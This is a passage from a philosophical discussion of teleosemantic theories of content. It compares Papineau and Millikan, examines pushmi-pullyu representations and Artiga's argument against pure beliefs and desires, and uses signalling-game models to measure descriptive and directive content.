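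But Papineau's principle concerns people who act on a belief that some action will bring about what they want, so it does not imply that people with true beliefs get whatever they want. The person on the track has no true belief of this kind to act on. If she believes that pulling at the ropes will free her, for example, her belief is false.

She may still pull at the ropes, because it is her only chance. Papineau sets such decisions aside and looks for a belief's truth condition in cases where people hold the belief with full confidence and use it in decisions that involve no uncertainty. The belief that a train is coming, for example, would get its content from people who can simply step back from the track. This answers the objection, but the account of truth then rests on a rather small part of what people do, since few real decisions are free of uncertainty.

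A useful false belief is a more awkward case for the theory. Suppose natural selection has made people inclined to believe before a battle that they will not be hurt, so that they don't flinch. This belief would be doing something it was selected to do even when false. Papineau distinguishes this special purpose from the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to satisfy desires, and ties truth only to the normal one. His example is Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather avoid a scratch than win. If Cuthbert believes he is safe, he will fight, which may be good for his genes. But he will get what he wants only if the belief is true.

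### Papineau and Millikan compared

Papineau and Millikan define satisfaction conditions in much the same way, and they agree about the contents of most ordinary beliefs and desires. Both would say that the monkey wants water and believes there is some in the stream.

Papineau and Millikan define truth conditions differently, however. Papineau's condition must guarantee success in suitable cases, while Millikan's is one of the Normal conditions, which only have to appear in the explanation of how beliefs have helped people in the past. Kingsbury points out that such a condition does not have to be necessary or sufficient for success on a given occasion. Millikan can therefore accept the cases of the burst pipe and the railway track without restricting her theory to decisions made with certainty.

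Papineau also counts only the satisfaction of desires as success. In the 1998 paper, he argues that Millikan goes wrong by counting any biological benefit. Millikan holds that the signal that makes a frog shoot out its tongue represents food, because the frog gains nothing by catching specks of dirt. Papineau asks why we should stop at food, since food that made the frog ill or sterile would not benefit it either. On his account, a creature that wants a fly believes that a fly is within reach, and this belief is not about the creature's health or offspring.

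The drawback of relying on desires is that frogs probably have none. In 1998 Papineau concluded that the frog's signal has no definite content. By 2003 he thought its content depends on which larger system we have in mind. For the system that catches prey, the signal represents a fly, and for the system that digests it, a source of nutrients. In 2016 he decided the signal belongs specifically to the prey-catching system and represents a flying insect in a certain direction. Millikan's theory has applied to frogs and people in the same way from the start.

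Millikan and Papineau also disagree about the role of desires in the mind. On Kingsbury's reading of Millikan, the consumers of a desire are the mechanisms that draw inferences and cause behaviour. When someone wants something sweet, these mechanisms combine the desire with beliefs about where to find sweet things. The digestive system benefits from the sugar, but it does not use the desire as a representation, so the sugar's effects on it are not what the desire is for. For Papineau, the desire is itself a consumer of beliefs. A monkey's thirst uses the monkey's beliefs about water, and the content of the thirst is its own specific function.

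Papineau's version is simpler, because it needs no separate rule that maps desires onto states of affairs. But it makes it harder to say why a desire is a representation, since hearts have specific functions too and represent nothing. Papineau considers this problem for genes, which could at best count as bare instructions to make certain proteins. He thinks that calling every state with a function a representation of that function would make the word useless. In his view, genes lack accompanying states that adjust their effects to the circumstances. Beliefs do this for desires. So although the contents of beliefs depend on those of desires, desires seem to need beliefs to count as representations.

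## Representations that describe and direct at once

Papineau holds that beliefs and desires depend on each other, but many animal signals do not seem to depend on a second state in this way. *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* describes how a hen that finds food gives a rapid, high-pitched call, which attracts her chicks and encourages them to feed. Millikan uses this call to introduce pushmi-pullyu representations, which she named after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. Each is a single state with both descriptive and directive content, rather than a conjunction of two separate representations.

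### The hen's call

Both contents follow from Millikan's definitions. The hen is the producer, and the consumer is whatever in a chick responds to the call. Hens kept calling and chicks kept responding because the call brought chicks to food, which they ate. The call therefore has the function of getting chicks to come and eat, and their doing so is its satisfaction condition. In the past, chicks that ran to the hen found food only when there was some beside her, so the presence of food is a Normal condition for the success of the chicks' response, and it is the call's truth condition.

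Like a bee dance, the call can be true but unsatisfied, for example if a fence keeps the chicks away from the food.

In English we need two clauses to express the contents of the hen's food call, "there is food here" and "come and eat". A listener could accept one clause and ignore the other. Millikan assumes that chicks can't do this with the call. On her assumption, the call leads straight to running, and where the chick runs depends on where the hen has found food. Such a chick doesn't reason from a belief about food and a desire to eat to the action of running, as it would in a practical inference. It also couldn't store the fact for later or consider what else to do about it. According to *Why language really is not a communication system*, Millikan concedes that it makes no sense to translate animal signals into language. A vervet's leopard call, for example, is not equivalent to a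 sentence that reports a leopard and adds an instruction to climb a tree.

Studies of chickens give some support to Millikan's assumption that selection favoured the hen's food call only for bringing chicks to food and so feeding them. Very young chicks peck at food and other objects indiscriminately and learn little by trial and error. After a hen's feeding display they feed more, mainly at the same source as the hen. But the display also helps them learn what is good to eat. If selection also favoured the call for what chicks learn from it, then they keep some of the information for later meals, and the call is slightly less closely tied to one action.

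### Why such states may have come first

Millikan argues that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a purely descriptive state only by combining it with a goal, and a purely directive state only by combining it with facts. Separate beliefs and desires are therefore useless to an animal that can't make practical inferences, whereas pushmi-pullyu representations don't require that ability. Millikan adds that evolution often turns structures with several jobs into more specialised ones, which is how she thinks beliefs and desires developed. Millikan (2001), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, again holds that the most primitive representations both describe facts and direct action.

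Representing facts and goals separately is more flexible than using pushmi-pullyu representations, which would explain why separate representations evolved later. Suppose an animal can register ten kinds of fact and have ten goals. If it can combine any fact with any goal, it needs only twenty kinds of state. If it has only pushmi-pullyu representations, it may need a hundred, one for each pairing. But for an animal with few things to do, a few fixed pairings would take fewer resources than a general capacity for inference.

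This argument is about what would have been useful, and Millikan gives no direct evidence of the order in which these states evolved. Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, finds two possible intermediate steps in Millikan's later work. Some animals act on what they perceive only when they have the right motivation, so a predator chases the prey it sees if it is hungry but not if it is full. Others can perceive several uses for one object, as chimpanzees do when they use leaves as sponges, napkins and cushions. Danón reports Millikan's view that descriptive and directive representations gradually separate as animals become more sophisticated.

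### Intentions

The hen's call has two different contents, that food is present and that the chicks are to eat it. Millikan suggests that human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu representations, but that their two contents coincide. Suppose a woman intends to visit her sister on Friday. The intention has the function of getting her to go, so her going is its satisfaction condition. She also relies on the intention when she makes other plans, such as booking the dentist for Thursday instead of Friday. This planning works in the Normal way only if she goes on Friday, so her going is also the intention's truth condition.

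Unlike the belief about the umbrella, an intention is supposed to bring about the thing that makes it true. Millikan's definitions still distinguish its directive role from its descriptive one. The visit is the satisfaction condition because the intention has the function of producing it, and the truth condition because the woman's other plans depend on it.

Millikan's main reason for this proposal is that the brain already needs a representation of what a person is going to do in order to guide her action, so making a second copy for planning would be wasteful. Millikan also cites Marc Jeannerod's evidence that imagining a movement and performing it partly involve the same area of the brain. This evidence fits her proposal but doesn't establish it, because the same area could contain two separate states.

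The proposal would also explain the common assumption that people can't sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. Philosophers tend to treat this as a question about the concept of intention, whereas for Millikan it would be a fact about the brain. But the assumption seems to have exceptions. A man may sincerely intend to give up smoking but doubt that he will manage it. His intention directs him, but he doesn't rely on it as a description of his future, so he doesn't promise his doctor that he will quit. If there are such cases, people can at least use the directive side of an intention without the descriptive side.

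### Opportunities for action

The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive affordances, or opportunities for action, such as a gap to pass through or a branch to grasp. Millikan suggests that such perceptions are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe the layout of the surroundings and represent ways of moving through them. She counts the representation of a possible action as directive because representing what an animal can do would be pointless unless it sometimes led the animal to do it. She compares these representations to desires, which also need to produce their own fulfilment only occasionally.

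This comparison is not entirely convincing. A monkey may see a dozen branches it could jump to. If its perception of each branch had the function of producing a jump to that branch, then whenever the monkey jumped to one, the other eleven perceptions would fail to perform their function. But the monkey is supposed to choose one branch and leave the others alone. An unsatisfied desire is different, since it usually leaves the animal with something to do. Danón describes the directive side of some of these states as only "potentially directive", which seems more accurate here. Until the monkey settles on a branch, its perception seems mainly to describe what it can do.

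### Peas and meetings

A parent tells a child who is eating peas by hand, "We don't eat peas with our fingers." As a description this looks false, at least of the child. Millikan holds that such sentences function to produce true expectations about how people behave and, at the same time, matching behaviour in the hearer. Both functions belong to the sentence's conventional use because speakers keep using such sentences for both effects. The parent is therefore not just describing a custom and hinting that the child should follow it.

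This sentence produces the thought that this is what one does, which Millikan thinks is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. Such thoughts would help people coordinate. A driver who thinks that one drives on the right will keep to the right and expect other drivers to do the same.

The two contents overlap in these cases but are not identical, because the expectation concerns people in general and the directive concerns the hearer. Different hearers may also need different contents from the same sentence. In another of Millikan's examples, a university catalogue states that professors will hold office hours every day during registration week. This gives professors an intention but gives students only information. The sentence can therefore both describe and direct even if no student has a pushmi-pullyu representation.

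*Conventions and belief-desire psychology* objects that people need more than a disposition to conform in order to follow a convention, because they must also acquire true beliefs about what it requires. Millikan could reply that the driver's thought already contains this information. But people can have the information without conforming. A visitor may know that her hosts never eat peas with their fingers, and correctly predict that they won't tonight, while she happily eats her own that way. Her representation of the norm is purely descriptive. Millikan can accept this case, since she claims only that pushmi-pullyu representations may be the primary way people grasp norms.

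"The meeting is adjourned" is more complicated. Suppose the chair says this but the members ignore it and debate three more motions. It seems right to say that they debated these motions after the meeting was adjourned, yet it is also somewhat tempting to say that the chair's sentence was not true. Millikan explains this by giving the sentence two truth conditions. The first is that the speaker is adjourning the meeting, which requires only that the right person speaks at the right time. The second is that the proceedings then end, because the sentence leads members to expect this. This second condition is also the satisfaction condition, because the sentence is supposed to make the members stop.

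In the case of the three extra motions, the chair has adjourned the meeting, but neither the other truth condition nor the satisfaction condition is met. Conversely, if everyone mistakes a guest for the chair and goes home when the guest says the words, nobody has adjourned the meeting, but the expectations come true and the directive is satisfied.

This explains our conflicting reactions well, but the explanation depends on why people use such sentences, not on how the members' minds work. It would be just as good if each member formed a separate belief and a separate intention on hearing the chair.

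### Using one half alone

In 2020 the philosopher Mark Bauer accepted that pushmi-pullyu representations help explain simple organisms, but argued that they explain little or nothing about signalling in complex animals, affordances, or human thought and language. Artiga had suggested that the notion conflicts with Millikan's theory of content. Bauer replied that the reasons for accepting the notion don't depend on any particular theory of content, so a conflict would count against the theory.

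Bauer's test for these states relies on the fact that one can infer A from "A and B" and then reason with A alone. Suppose an organism has a state with the contents A and B, and also has the information that if A, then C. If it can isolate A and conclude C, Bauer holds that the original state was a conjunction, and so by definition not a pushmi-pullyu representation. He allows that a pushmi-pullyu representation might take part in some inferences as a whole, as long as the organism cannot take it apart or assemble it from separate pieces.

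A chick might learn that bigger chicks gather wherever there is food. If it hears the hen call, concludes that the bigger chicks will be there, and stays away, it has used the information about food without following the instruction to come and eat. By Bauer's test, the state the call produces in this chick is a conjunction.

Some animals seem to use calls flexibly. Rogers, Stewart and Kaplan (2018), in *Food Calls in Common Marmosets, Callithrix jacchus*, studied a call that marmosets give when they discover insects but not when they discover fruit. When the researchers played it to marmosets eating banana, the animals stopped eating and went to look in a container where they had found insects before. A more general food call did not have this effect. The marmosets may have combined the information that there were insects with a memory of the container. But they may instead have learned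 to go to the container when they heard the call, which would not require isolating the information about insects.

*Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* describes similar evidence from birds. After hearing their species' call for snakes, Japanese tits approach and scan sticks that move like snakes along the ground or a tree trunk, but not swinging sticks. The call seems to make them look for a snake. The paper itself studied a bonobo, in which alarm calls evoked mental representations but food calls did not, so even within one animal, whether a call evokes a representation may depend on the type of call. *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, argues more generally that calls which refer to specific things evoke representations of those things in hearers. This would count against the idea that such calls only trigger reflexes, but it would not show that hearers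 can reason with the descriptive content alone, as Bauer's test requires.

Bauer's test is less decisive for people, because a person can draw a conclusion from a state that has no separate part corresponding to that conclusion. For example, anyone who believes that Ann is Bob's sister can infer that Ann is female, but it doesn't follow that the original belief was a conjunction with "Ann is female" as one of its parts. Similarly, a woman who hears "Look out!" may duck before she has time to think, and then work out that something must have been flying towards her. Her later reasoning doesn't show that she ducked because of a practical inference. To find out whether a pushmi-pullyu representation explains her ducking, we need to know what caused it on that occasion, not just what she can infer.

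Intentions are a harder case for Millikan, because people regularly reason from what they are going to do, as the woman who books the dentist for Thursday does. But if the descriptive and directive contents of her intention are the same, there is no separate content for her to isolate, and she reasons from the same content that she acts on. Her reasoning therefore doesn't show whether her brain contains one state with two uses or a belief and a separate directive state.

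Bauer also concludes that pushmi-pullyu representations are at best borderline representations, because they do not enter into the inferences that combine facts with goals. This does not challenge Millikan's explanation of the contents of the hen's call, but it makes inference important to whether the call is a representation at all. Papineau denied that genes are representations because they lack accompanying states to adjust their effects to the circumstances, which suggests a less demanding standard. The hen's call needs no accompanying state to make this adjustment, because it already varies with the location of the food and sends the chicks to the right place.

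## The argument that every representation must do both

Millikan thinks that single states once had both descriptive and directive content, and that beliefs and desires developed when the two kinds of content separated into different states. In 2014 Marc Artiga argued that her own definitions make this separation impossible. He concludes that if the simplest signals both describe and direct, every other representation must do both too, including the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet and the desire to keep dry.

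### The argument step by step

Artiga starts from what a theory like Millikan's requires of any representation. Its producer must have the function of helping a consumer by making the representation when a certain condition obtains. The consumer must have the function of producing some effect, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how it has produced that effect must mention the condition. Artiga's argument does not apply to theories in which the producer alone determines content.

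The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer with these functions.
2. If something stands between such a producer and consumer, then some condition must appear in the explanation of the consumer's success, and the thing is supposed to make the consumer produce some effect.
3. A representation describes the condition that appears in this explanation.
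4. A representation directs the effect that it is supposed to make its consumer produce.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. Artiga adds that this holds necessarily, because teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is, much as chemistry has a theory of what water is. If the definitions are right, they cover every possible representation, not just actual ones.

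The argument gives the beaver's splash the same two contents that Millikan assigns to it. The splash describes danger, because danger explains why diving was useful, and it directs the other beavers to dive, because that is what it is supposed to make them do. The argument uses only features that the definitions require of all representations, so it should apply to human beliefs as well as to simple signals like the splash.

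### Two costs and a simpler rival

If Artiga is right, pure beliefs and pure desires are impossible. The claim that no creature could ever have a state that only describes is much harder to accept than the claim that most representations, or even all actual ones, have both descriptive and directive content. Orders such as "Close the door!" also seem purely directive. Millikan and Papineau want to leave room for pure representations, and Shea later added a clause to his theory to block the result that every representation has both contents.

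The other drawback is that pushmi-pullyu representations would lose their main attraction. Any theory of representation has to explain where directive content comes from. Millikan's proposal seems to take the first step, because the simplest signals would already have directive content, which would only need to separate from descriptive content later. If the two can never separate, the proposal does not explain how there could be desires.

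Artiga therefore compares it with what he calls the Simple Account, on which simple signals only describe. Red-backed salamanders, for example, forage less when they smell predators such as garter snakes. On the Simple Account, the inner signal that the smell produces represents that a predator is around, and the reduced foraging is just the salamander's response. Millikan would add that the signal also directs the salamander to forage less. Artiga sees no advantage in this addition if it doesn't help explain desires.

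The Simple Account does not explain desires either, so at best this argument shows that the two proposals are equally incomplete. The choice of description over direction also seems to come from the order of Artiga's definitions, which assign descriptive content first and treat directive content as optional. One could just as well begin with the consumer's effects and say that the splash only means *dive*. The history that explains why beavers splash includes both the danger and the diving, and the Simple Account's only reason for ignoring the diving is simplicity. Artiga does not endorse the account. He leaves open whether teleosemanticists should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or revise their definitions of representation and content, while Bauer would say the definitions are at fault.

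Artiga also thinks his argument explains why Millikan finds pushmi-pullyu representations almost everywhere. If her definitions imply that every representation has both descriptive and directive content, we should expect her to find them widely. Her examples include animal signals, perceptions, intentions and words like "rude", which she suggests both describe behaviour and induce an attitude towards it.

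### States with many uses

An obvious reply is that only some representations are supposed to produce a particular effect. In *The Roots of Reason* (2003), Papineau wrote that when an inner state is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour, "it will cease to have any imperative content". Millikan similarly held in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) that some representations of the properties of objects describe an animal's surroundings "without yet saying what is to be done".

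Artiga traces this idea to Kim Sterelny's distinction between coupled and decoupled representations. The salamander's signal is coupled to a response because it automatically reduces foraging. The belief about the umbrella is decoupled from any particular response, since how the woman acts on the belief depends on what she wants. On this proposal, only coupled representations have directive content.

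The proposal depends on how automatic the response is, not on how many responses there are. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever when a light goes on, but does so only when it is hungry. Its representation of the light can lead to two behaviours, depending on its hunger. Artiga thinks this representation should still count as both descriptive and directive, and reads Millikan as agreeing.

One of Artiga's objections is that this proposal would explain beliefs but not desires. A state that is no longer tied to a particular response loses its directive content and becomes purely descriptive. But nothing in the proposal explains how a state could lose its descriptive content and keep its directive content. This objection seems right, so anyone defending pure desires has to add something to the proposal.

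Artiga also objects that even decoupled states must have a definite set of effects. He imagines that after a splash some beavers hide, some run away, some rush to the splash to attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop and think. A teleosemanticist can still say what the splash describes, because all these responses are useful only if a predator is near. Millikan deals with the many uses of the umbrella belief in the same way.

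But to find the condition on which all the useful responses depend, we must first know which responses count, since not everything a beaver has done after a splash is relevant. Artiga argues that without a definite set of relevant effects, nothing would determine whether the splash described a predator or something else. So a representation with definite descriptive content must have a definite set of effects that it is supposed to produce, even if the set is large. He allows that its directive content may be much less definite than that of a coupled state, but his conclusion requires only that it have some directive content.

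Artiga argues that any other difference proposed as the boundary between simple and sophisticated representations must be objective and must explain why the two have different kinds of *content*. For instance, it isn't enough that only sophisticated representations can be about abstract things, because this gives no reason to think that they lack directive content. He also doubts that there is a sharp boundary, since teleosemanticists usually see a continuum from the simplest representations to human thought. Millikan, for example, holds that chemical messengers in the body are representations in the way that zero is a number. They are a limiting case, but one that helps us understand the others.

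### Millikan's reply

Millikan replied to Artiga in a 2023 comment in *Erkenntnis*, after finding that several newer papers and dissertations treated his argument as definitive. She maintains that the argument rests on misunderstandings of her position, and that Artiga's summary of teleosemantics leaves out central features of her theory that are incompatible with his argument and conclusions.

Artiga's argument differs from Millikan's earlier work in two ways that could matter here. His definitions contain no mapping rule, and under his last premise a representation directs *any* effect it is supposed to have on its consumer. Millikan's 1995 definition is narrower, because it requires the representation to guide its users so that they produce its satisfaction condition.

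Millikan holds that the function of "The bridge is closed" is to produce a true belief in the hearer. On Artiga's premise, the sentence would therefore direct the hearer to believe that the bridge is closed, and every declarative sentence would be partly an order. Millikan treats ordinary declaratives as purely descriptive, so she can't accept the premise as it stands and needs a narrower definition.

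It is less clear that her own definition avoids this result, since different sentences systematically produce different beliefs. But her remark about bees suggests how she could avoid it. There is some evidence that bees have an inner map of their surroundings and that a dance makes them mark the nectar on it. Millikan says that if bees use this mark only to fly to the nectar and collect it, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation. She finds it reasonable to say the same of the dance if its only immediate function is to produce such a mark. By similar reasoning, a sentence whose only immediate function is to produce a belief should have the same kind of content as the belief, so it should be purely descriptive only if the belief is.

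### Helping and directing

Artiga's argument therefore depends on his claim that a representation is supposed to *make* its consumer do something. He considers the objection that it might only be supposed to *help* its consumer. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* draws a similar distinction between descriptive signs, which enable a consumer to do its own work, and directive signs, which guide its action.

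Artiga answers that helping a consumer can only mean helping it perform its functions, so the two claims may not differ. He could cite a passage in which Millikan says that even the belief that persimmons cure mumps has the function of helping to produce later stages of a process.

But a thing can contribute to a task without determining what the task is. A road map helps a driver get to York, and would help her just as much if she wanted to go to Leeds. The belief about the umbrella contributes to the woman's actions in a similar way, as we can see by varying her beliefs and desires separately.

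| | She wants to keep dry | She wants her neighbour to have the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **She believes the umbrella is in the closet** | She goes to the closet | She sends him to the closet |
| **She believes the umbrella is in the car** | She goes to the car | She sends him to the car |

Both actions in the top row depend on the umbrella being in the closet but are supposed to have different results. Both actions in the left-hand column are supposed to keep the woman dry but depend on different facts. The uses of a belief therefore share a condition, and the uses of a desire share a result. The uses of an ordinary beaver's splash share both, since each time there is supposed to be danger and the other beavers are supposed to dive.

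This difference is objective and explains why the states have different kinds of content, so it seems to be what Artiga was asking for. It also supplies the missing explanation of desires. A state can lose its directive content by becoming decoupled from particular results, and its descriptive content by becoming decoupled from particular circumstances. Both changes could happen gradually. Just as whales can't walk even though they evolved by small steps from animals that could, a state can evolve by small steps from one with both kinds of content without keeping both.

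Artiga is right that a belief can have a definite truth condition only if there is a definite set of relevant effects, but these can be effects that the *consumer* has the function of producing. The woman's decision-making apparatus has the function of fulfilling her desires, and the fact that the umbrella is in the closet explains how her belief helps it do so. The belief itself need not have the function of making her do any of these things. Artiga also correctly points out that anyone who accepts pushmi-pullyu representations already agrees that many representations are supposed to make their consumers do something. But his argument requires this to be true of all representations.

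He could still say that the top row of the table is a set of effects that the belief directs. The belief would direct the woman to go to the closet *if* she wants to keep dry, to send her neighbour there *if* she wants him to have the umbrella, and so on. A mapping rule would not exclude this set, because the belief that the umbrella is in the car has a different set.

However, this conditional directive does not seem to explain anything. If the woman muddles her thoughts and walks to the car when she believes the umbrella is in the closet, her reasoning has failed to find an action that suits her beliefs and desires, which is its job whatever she believes. We don't need to add that she has failed to carry out a directive in her belief about the umbrella. By contrast, when a crosswind carries bees off course, we need the directive content of the particular dance to say where they should have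 gone.

Even when something is supposed to produce an effect, it may not direct that effect. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, takes an example from Carolyn Price. The heart's contractions are supposed to make the blood distribute oxygen and nutrients, but it would be odd to describe the heart as telling the blood to do this. Ward makes the same point about a nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract, and calls such states "triggers".

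Artiga's last premise is only about representations, so these examples don't directly refute it. But the nerve cell's firing seems to meet his definition of a representation. Other nerve cells produce it, the muscle uses it, and those cells and the muscle evolved together. If Ward is right that the firing is only a trigger, the definition is too broad, and a state can stand between a producer and a consumer without being directive.

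### Are there pure desires?

Desires are more difficult for Millikan than beliefs. The facts that help the woman keep dry vary from one occasion to the next, but one condition seems to stay the same, namely that being dry would be good for her. This is because, on Millikan's account, people are supposed to form desires whose fulfilment would benefit them. The condition also varies with the desire, as a mapping rule requires. The desire to keep dry would correspond to dryness being good for the woman, and the desire to eat would correspond to food being good for her. So by Millikan's definitions, a desire may also describe its object as beneficial.

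Millikan could reply that the consumer's job is only to fulfil the desire, and that the woman can get dry whether or not it benefits her. But beavers can also dive whether or not there is danger. Danger is part of what the splash describes only because we explain how diving benefited beavers, not just how they managed to dive. If the explanation has to include the benefit of diving, Millikan needs a reason for leaving out the benefit of keeping dry.

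Papineau's restriction to the belief-desire system would give a reason, but selection alone doesn't seem to justify the restriction. Some philosophers would happily drop it, since they think that wanting something involves seeing it as good. They would accept Artiga's conclusion about desires, even though his argument doesn't seem to work for beliefs.

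## Measuring directive content in signalling models

Artiga asks whether a representation has directive content at all. Other philosophers have used simple mathematical models of communication to ask how closely a signal corresponds to the world and how closely it corresponds to behaviour. David Lewis introduced these models in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire meanings without anybody first agreeing on them in words.

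### Lewis's game

Suppose one monkey, the sender, sees a leopard or an eagle with equal probability and gives one of two calls. Another monkey, the receiver, hears the call but can't see the predator. The receiver then climbs a tree, which is the right response to a leopard, or hides in a bush, which is the right response to an eagle. Both monkeys get a payoff of 1 if the receiver responds correctly and 0 otherwise, so their interests coincide.

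The sender's strategy assigns a call to each predator, and the receiver's strategy assigns an act to each call. Each monkey has four possible strategies, and two of the sixteen combinations always succeed. In one, the sender gives the first call for leopards and the second for eagles, and the receiver climbs when it hears the first and hides when it hears the second. The other swaps the calls. Lewis named these combinations signalling systems. If the sender gives the same call whatever it sees, the receiver can do no better than guess, and the average payoff is 1/2.

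Signalling systems can evolve without anyone planning them. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger 2007) models this with the replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies that do better than average become more common. With two equally likely states, a population almost always ends up with a signalling system. If one state is more likely or there are more than two states, the population can end up with a mixture of strategies that communicates only partly or not at all.

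Once the monkeys have a signalling system, we can translate the first call equally well as "there is a leopard" or as "climb a tree". The sender gives it when and only when there is a leopard, and the receiver climbs when and only when it hears the call. The payoffs don't favour either translation, because they depend only on whether the act suits the state. Huttegger therefore takes such signals to refer to pairs of states and acts, and Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, describes them as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives. Millikan would say the call has both contents, and Artiga's argument implies the same.

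### Who deliberates

Lewis suggested distinguishing reports from orders by who has to deliberate. A signal is descriptive if only the receiver does, directive if only the sender does, and neutral if both descriptions fit.

Huttegger applies this to real vervet monkey calls. When vervets hear the snake call, they stand on their hind legs and look around before deciding what to do, so the call resembles a report. The leopard call usually sends them straight up a tree, so it resembles an order. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for aerial predators and another for ground predators, but they sometimes use the aerial call for a ground predator that is close and the ground call for a bird that is far away. Huttegger suggests that the aerial call is an order to react fast and the ground call is a report that leaves time to decide.

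In Huttegger's model, the sender chooses a signal, the receiver chooses an act, and each also chooses whether to deliberate. "Deliberating" covers any processing of information that leads to an output, even in a single cell. In one state, the players earn 1 only if the sender deliberates, the receiver doesn't, and the receiver performs the right act. In the other state, the receiver has to deliberate and the sender must not.

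Each player now has sixteen strategies. There are 54 pairs of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, but only two in which either player would lose by doing so. Both are signalling systems in which the right player deliberates in each state, so one signal is directive and the other descriptive. In Huttegger's simulations, every population ended up with one of these two pairs, each about half the time. He also proved that, for a continuous version of the dynamics, almost every population that starts with all the strategies present ends up with one of the two.

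Huttegger then relaxed the payoffs, so that the players earn 1/2 if the wrong player deliberates but the receiver still performs the right act. This adds four stable outcomes in which one player always deliberates and the other never does, so the signals are either all reports or all orders. The average payoff in these outcomes is 3/4, and about a fifth of the simulated populations ended up in one of them.

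The payoffs already specify who should deliberate in each state, so the model shows that selection can find a useful division of labour but doesn't explain why that division is useful. Deliberation also doesn't seem to determine content. A vervet that climbs without deliberating still gains from climbing only if there is a leopard. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) reports a related objection that Kevin Zollman made in 2011. He objected that in the outcomes that interest Huttegger, each signal still corresponds perfectly to both a state and an act, whereas a report should correspond perfectly only to the state, and an order only to the act.

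### Two receivers

Zollman's own model does this by adding a second receiver. Suppose a lookout watches for deer on behalf of two hunters, Ann and Bob. If the deer are on Ann's side of the wood, she should drive them out while Bob waits, and if they are on Bob's side, the roles are reversed. The lookout can send each hunter either one beep or two over separate radios, and all three share the payoff.

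The lookout could send both hunters one beep when the deer are on Ann's side and two when they are on Bob's. One beep then makes Ann drive and Bob wait. Because it always goes with the same state but produces different acts, Zollman counts it as descriptive. The lookout could instead use one beep to make either hunter drive and two to make either hunter wait, which means sending Ann and Bob different signals. One beep then always produces the same act, but the lookout sends it to one of the hunters wherever the deer are, so it is directive.

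Both arrangements work perfectly, so a population could settle on either. But it could not have reports and orders at the same time, because each arrangement contains signals of only one type.

This matches the difference between beliefs, whose many uses share a condition, and desires, whose many uses share a result. But in Zollman's model the difference appears only when we average over both hunters. For Ann alone, one beep always goes with deer on her side and always makes her drive, just as in Lewis's game. Swapping one beep and two beeps on Bob's radio would turn either arrangement into the other without changing what anybody does. So the classification depends on treating a beep to Ann and a beep to Bob as the same signal. That is reasonable for a word in a shared language, or for a single brain state with several uses, but it needs justification when the channels are separate.

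Chen points out that neither model contains a report and an order about the same thing, like "The door is closed" and "Close the door." In Chen's model, each signal has two parts. One corresponds to a fact the sender sees. The other marks whether this fact is enough to determine what to do or whether the receiver must also check something only the receiver can see. Chen interprets the marker as imperative in the first case and indicative in the second. In simulations of learning, about a third of the pairs that learned to coordinate perfectly had a code that separates into these two parts.

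However, the "imperative" signals in this model are still about existing facts. The receiver learns that there is a leopard and needs no more information before climbing. "Close the door", by contrast, is about something the hearer is to bring about. So the model doesn't support the view, which Millikan rejects, that a report and an order start from the same neutral content and differ only in what is added to it.

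### Measuring the information

Zollman's test requires perfect correspondence, but few real signals correspond perfectly to anything. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply signalling games to signals inside an organism. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, credit that paper and Zollman with the principle that a state is directive if it carries more information about behaviour than about the world, descriptive if it carries more about the world, and pushmi-pullyu if it carries the same amount about both.

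Martínez and Barlassina measure information by mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *H* stands for uncertainty, the information that a signal carries about the state of the world is

*I*(state; signal) = *H*(state) − *H*(state | signal).

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose the monkey that sees the predator gives the right call 90% of the time, and the other monkey always climbs on hearing the leopard call and hides on hearing the eagle call. Before the call, the uncertainty about the predator is 1 bit. After it, one predator has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is

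−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The call therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the predator. The two calls are equally common and each determines what the receiver does, so the call carries 1 bit about the receiver's act. By this measure, it is more directive than descriptive.

Other error rates give different results:

| Sender gives the right call | Receiver performs the act that suits the call | Bits about the predator | Bits about the act |
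|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.53 | 1 |

Strictly applied, the principle implies that the call in the top row has no descriptive content. The same would be true if the sender made a mistake only once in a thousand calls, since the call would then carry about 0.99 bits about the predator. But if the sender never made a mistake, the call would suddenly have both kinds of content. Such signals are more plausibly directive to a greater or lesser degree, as the word "predominantly" in the title of the 2016 paper suggests. Descriptive and directive content could then separate gradually, as Millikan thinks they did.

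Martínez and Barlassina regard the principle as a fallible guide, not a definition. They combine it with another, on which a state is descriptive if it occurs closer to sensory input than to behaviour, and directive if it occurs closer to behaviour. A person's perception of a leafy tree, for example, carries a lot of information about the tree but little about what the person will do next. A motor command to move a hand comes late in the process and carries a lot of information about the movement.

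### Is pain an order?

Many philosophers think pain represents damage to the body, but imperativists hold that it is a command. In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez describe the command in Klein's version as roughly "Protect this body part". They point out that a pain can grow or fade during the day while the injury seems to stay the same, so pain is a poor guide to the state of the body.

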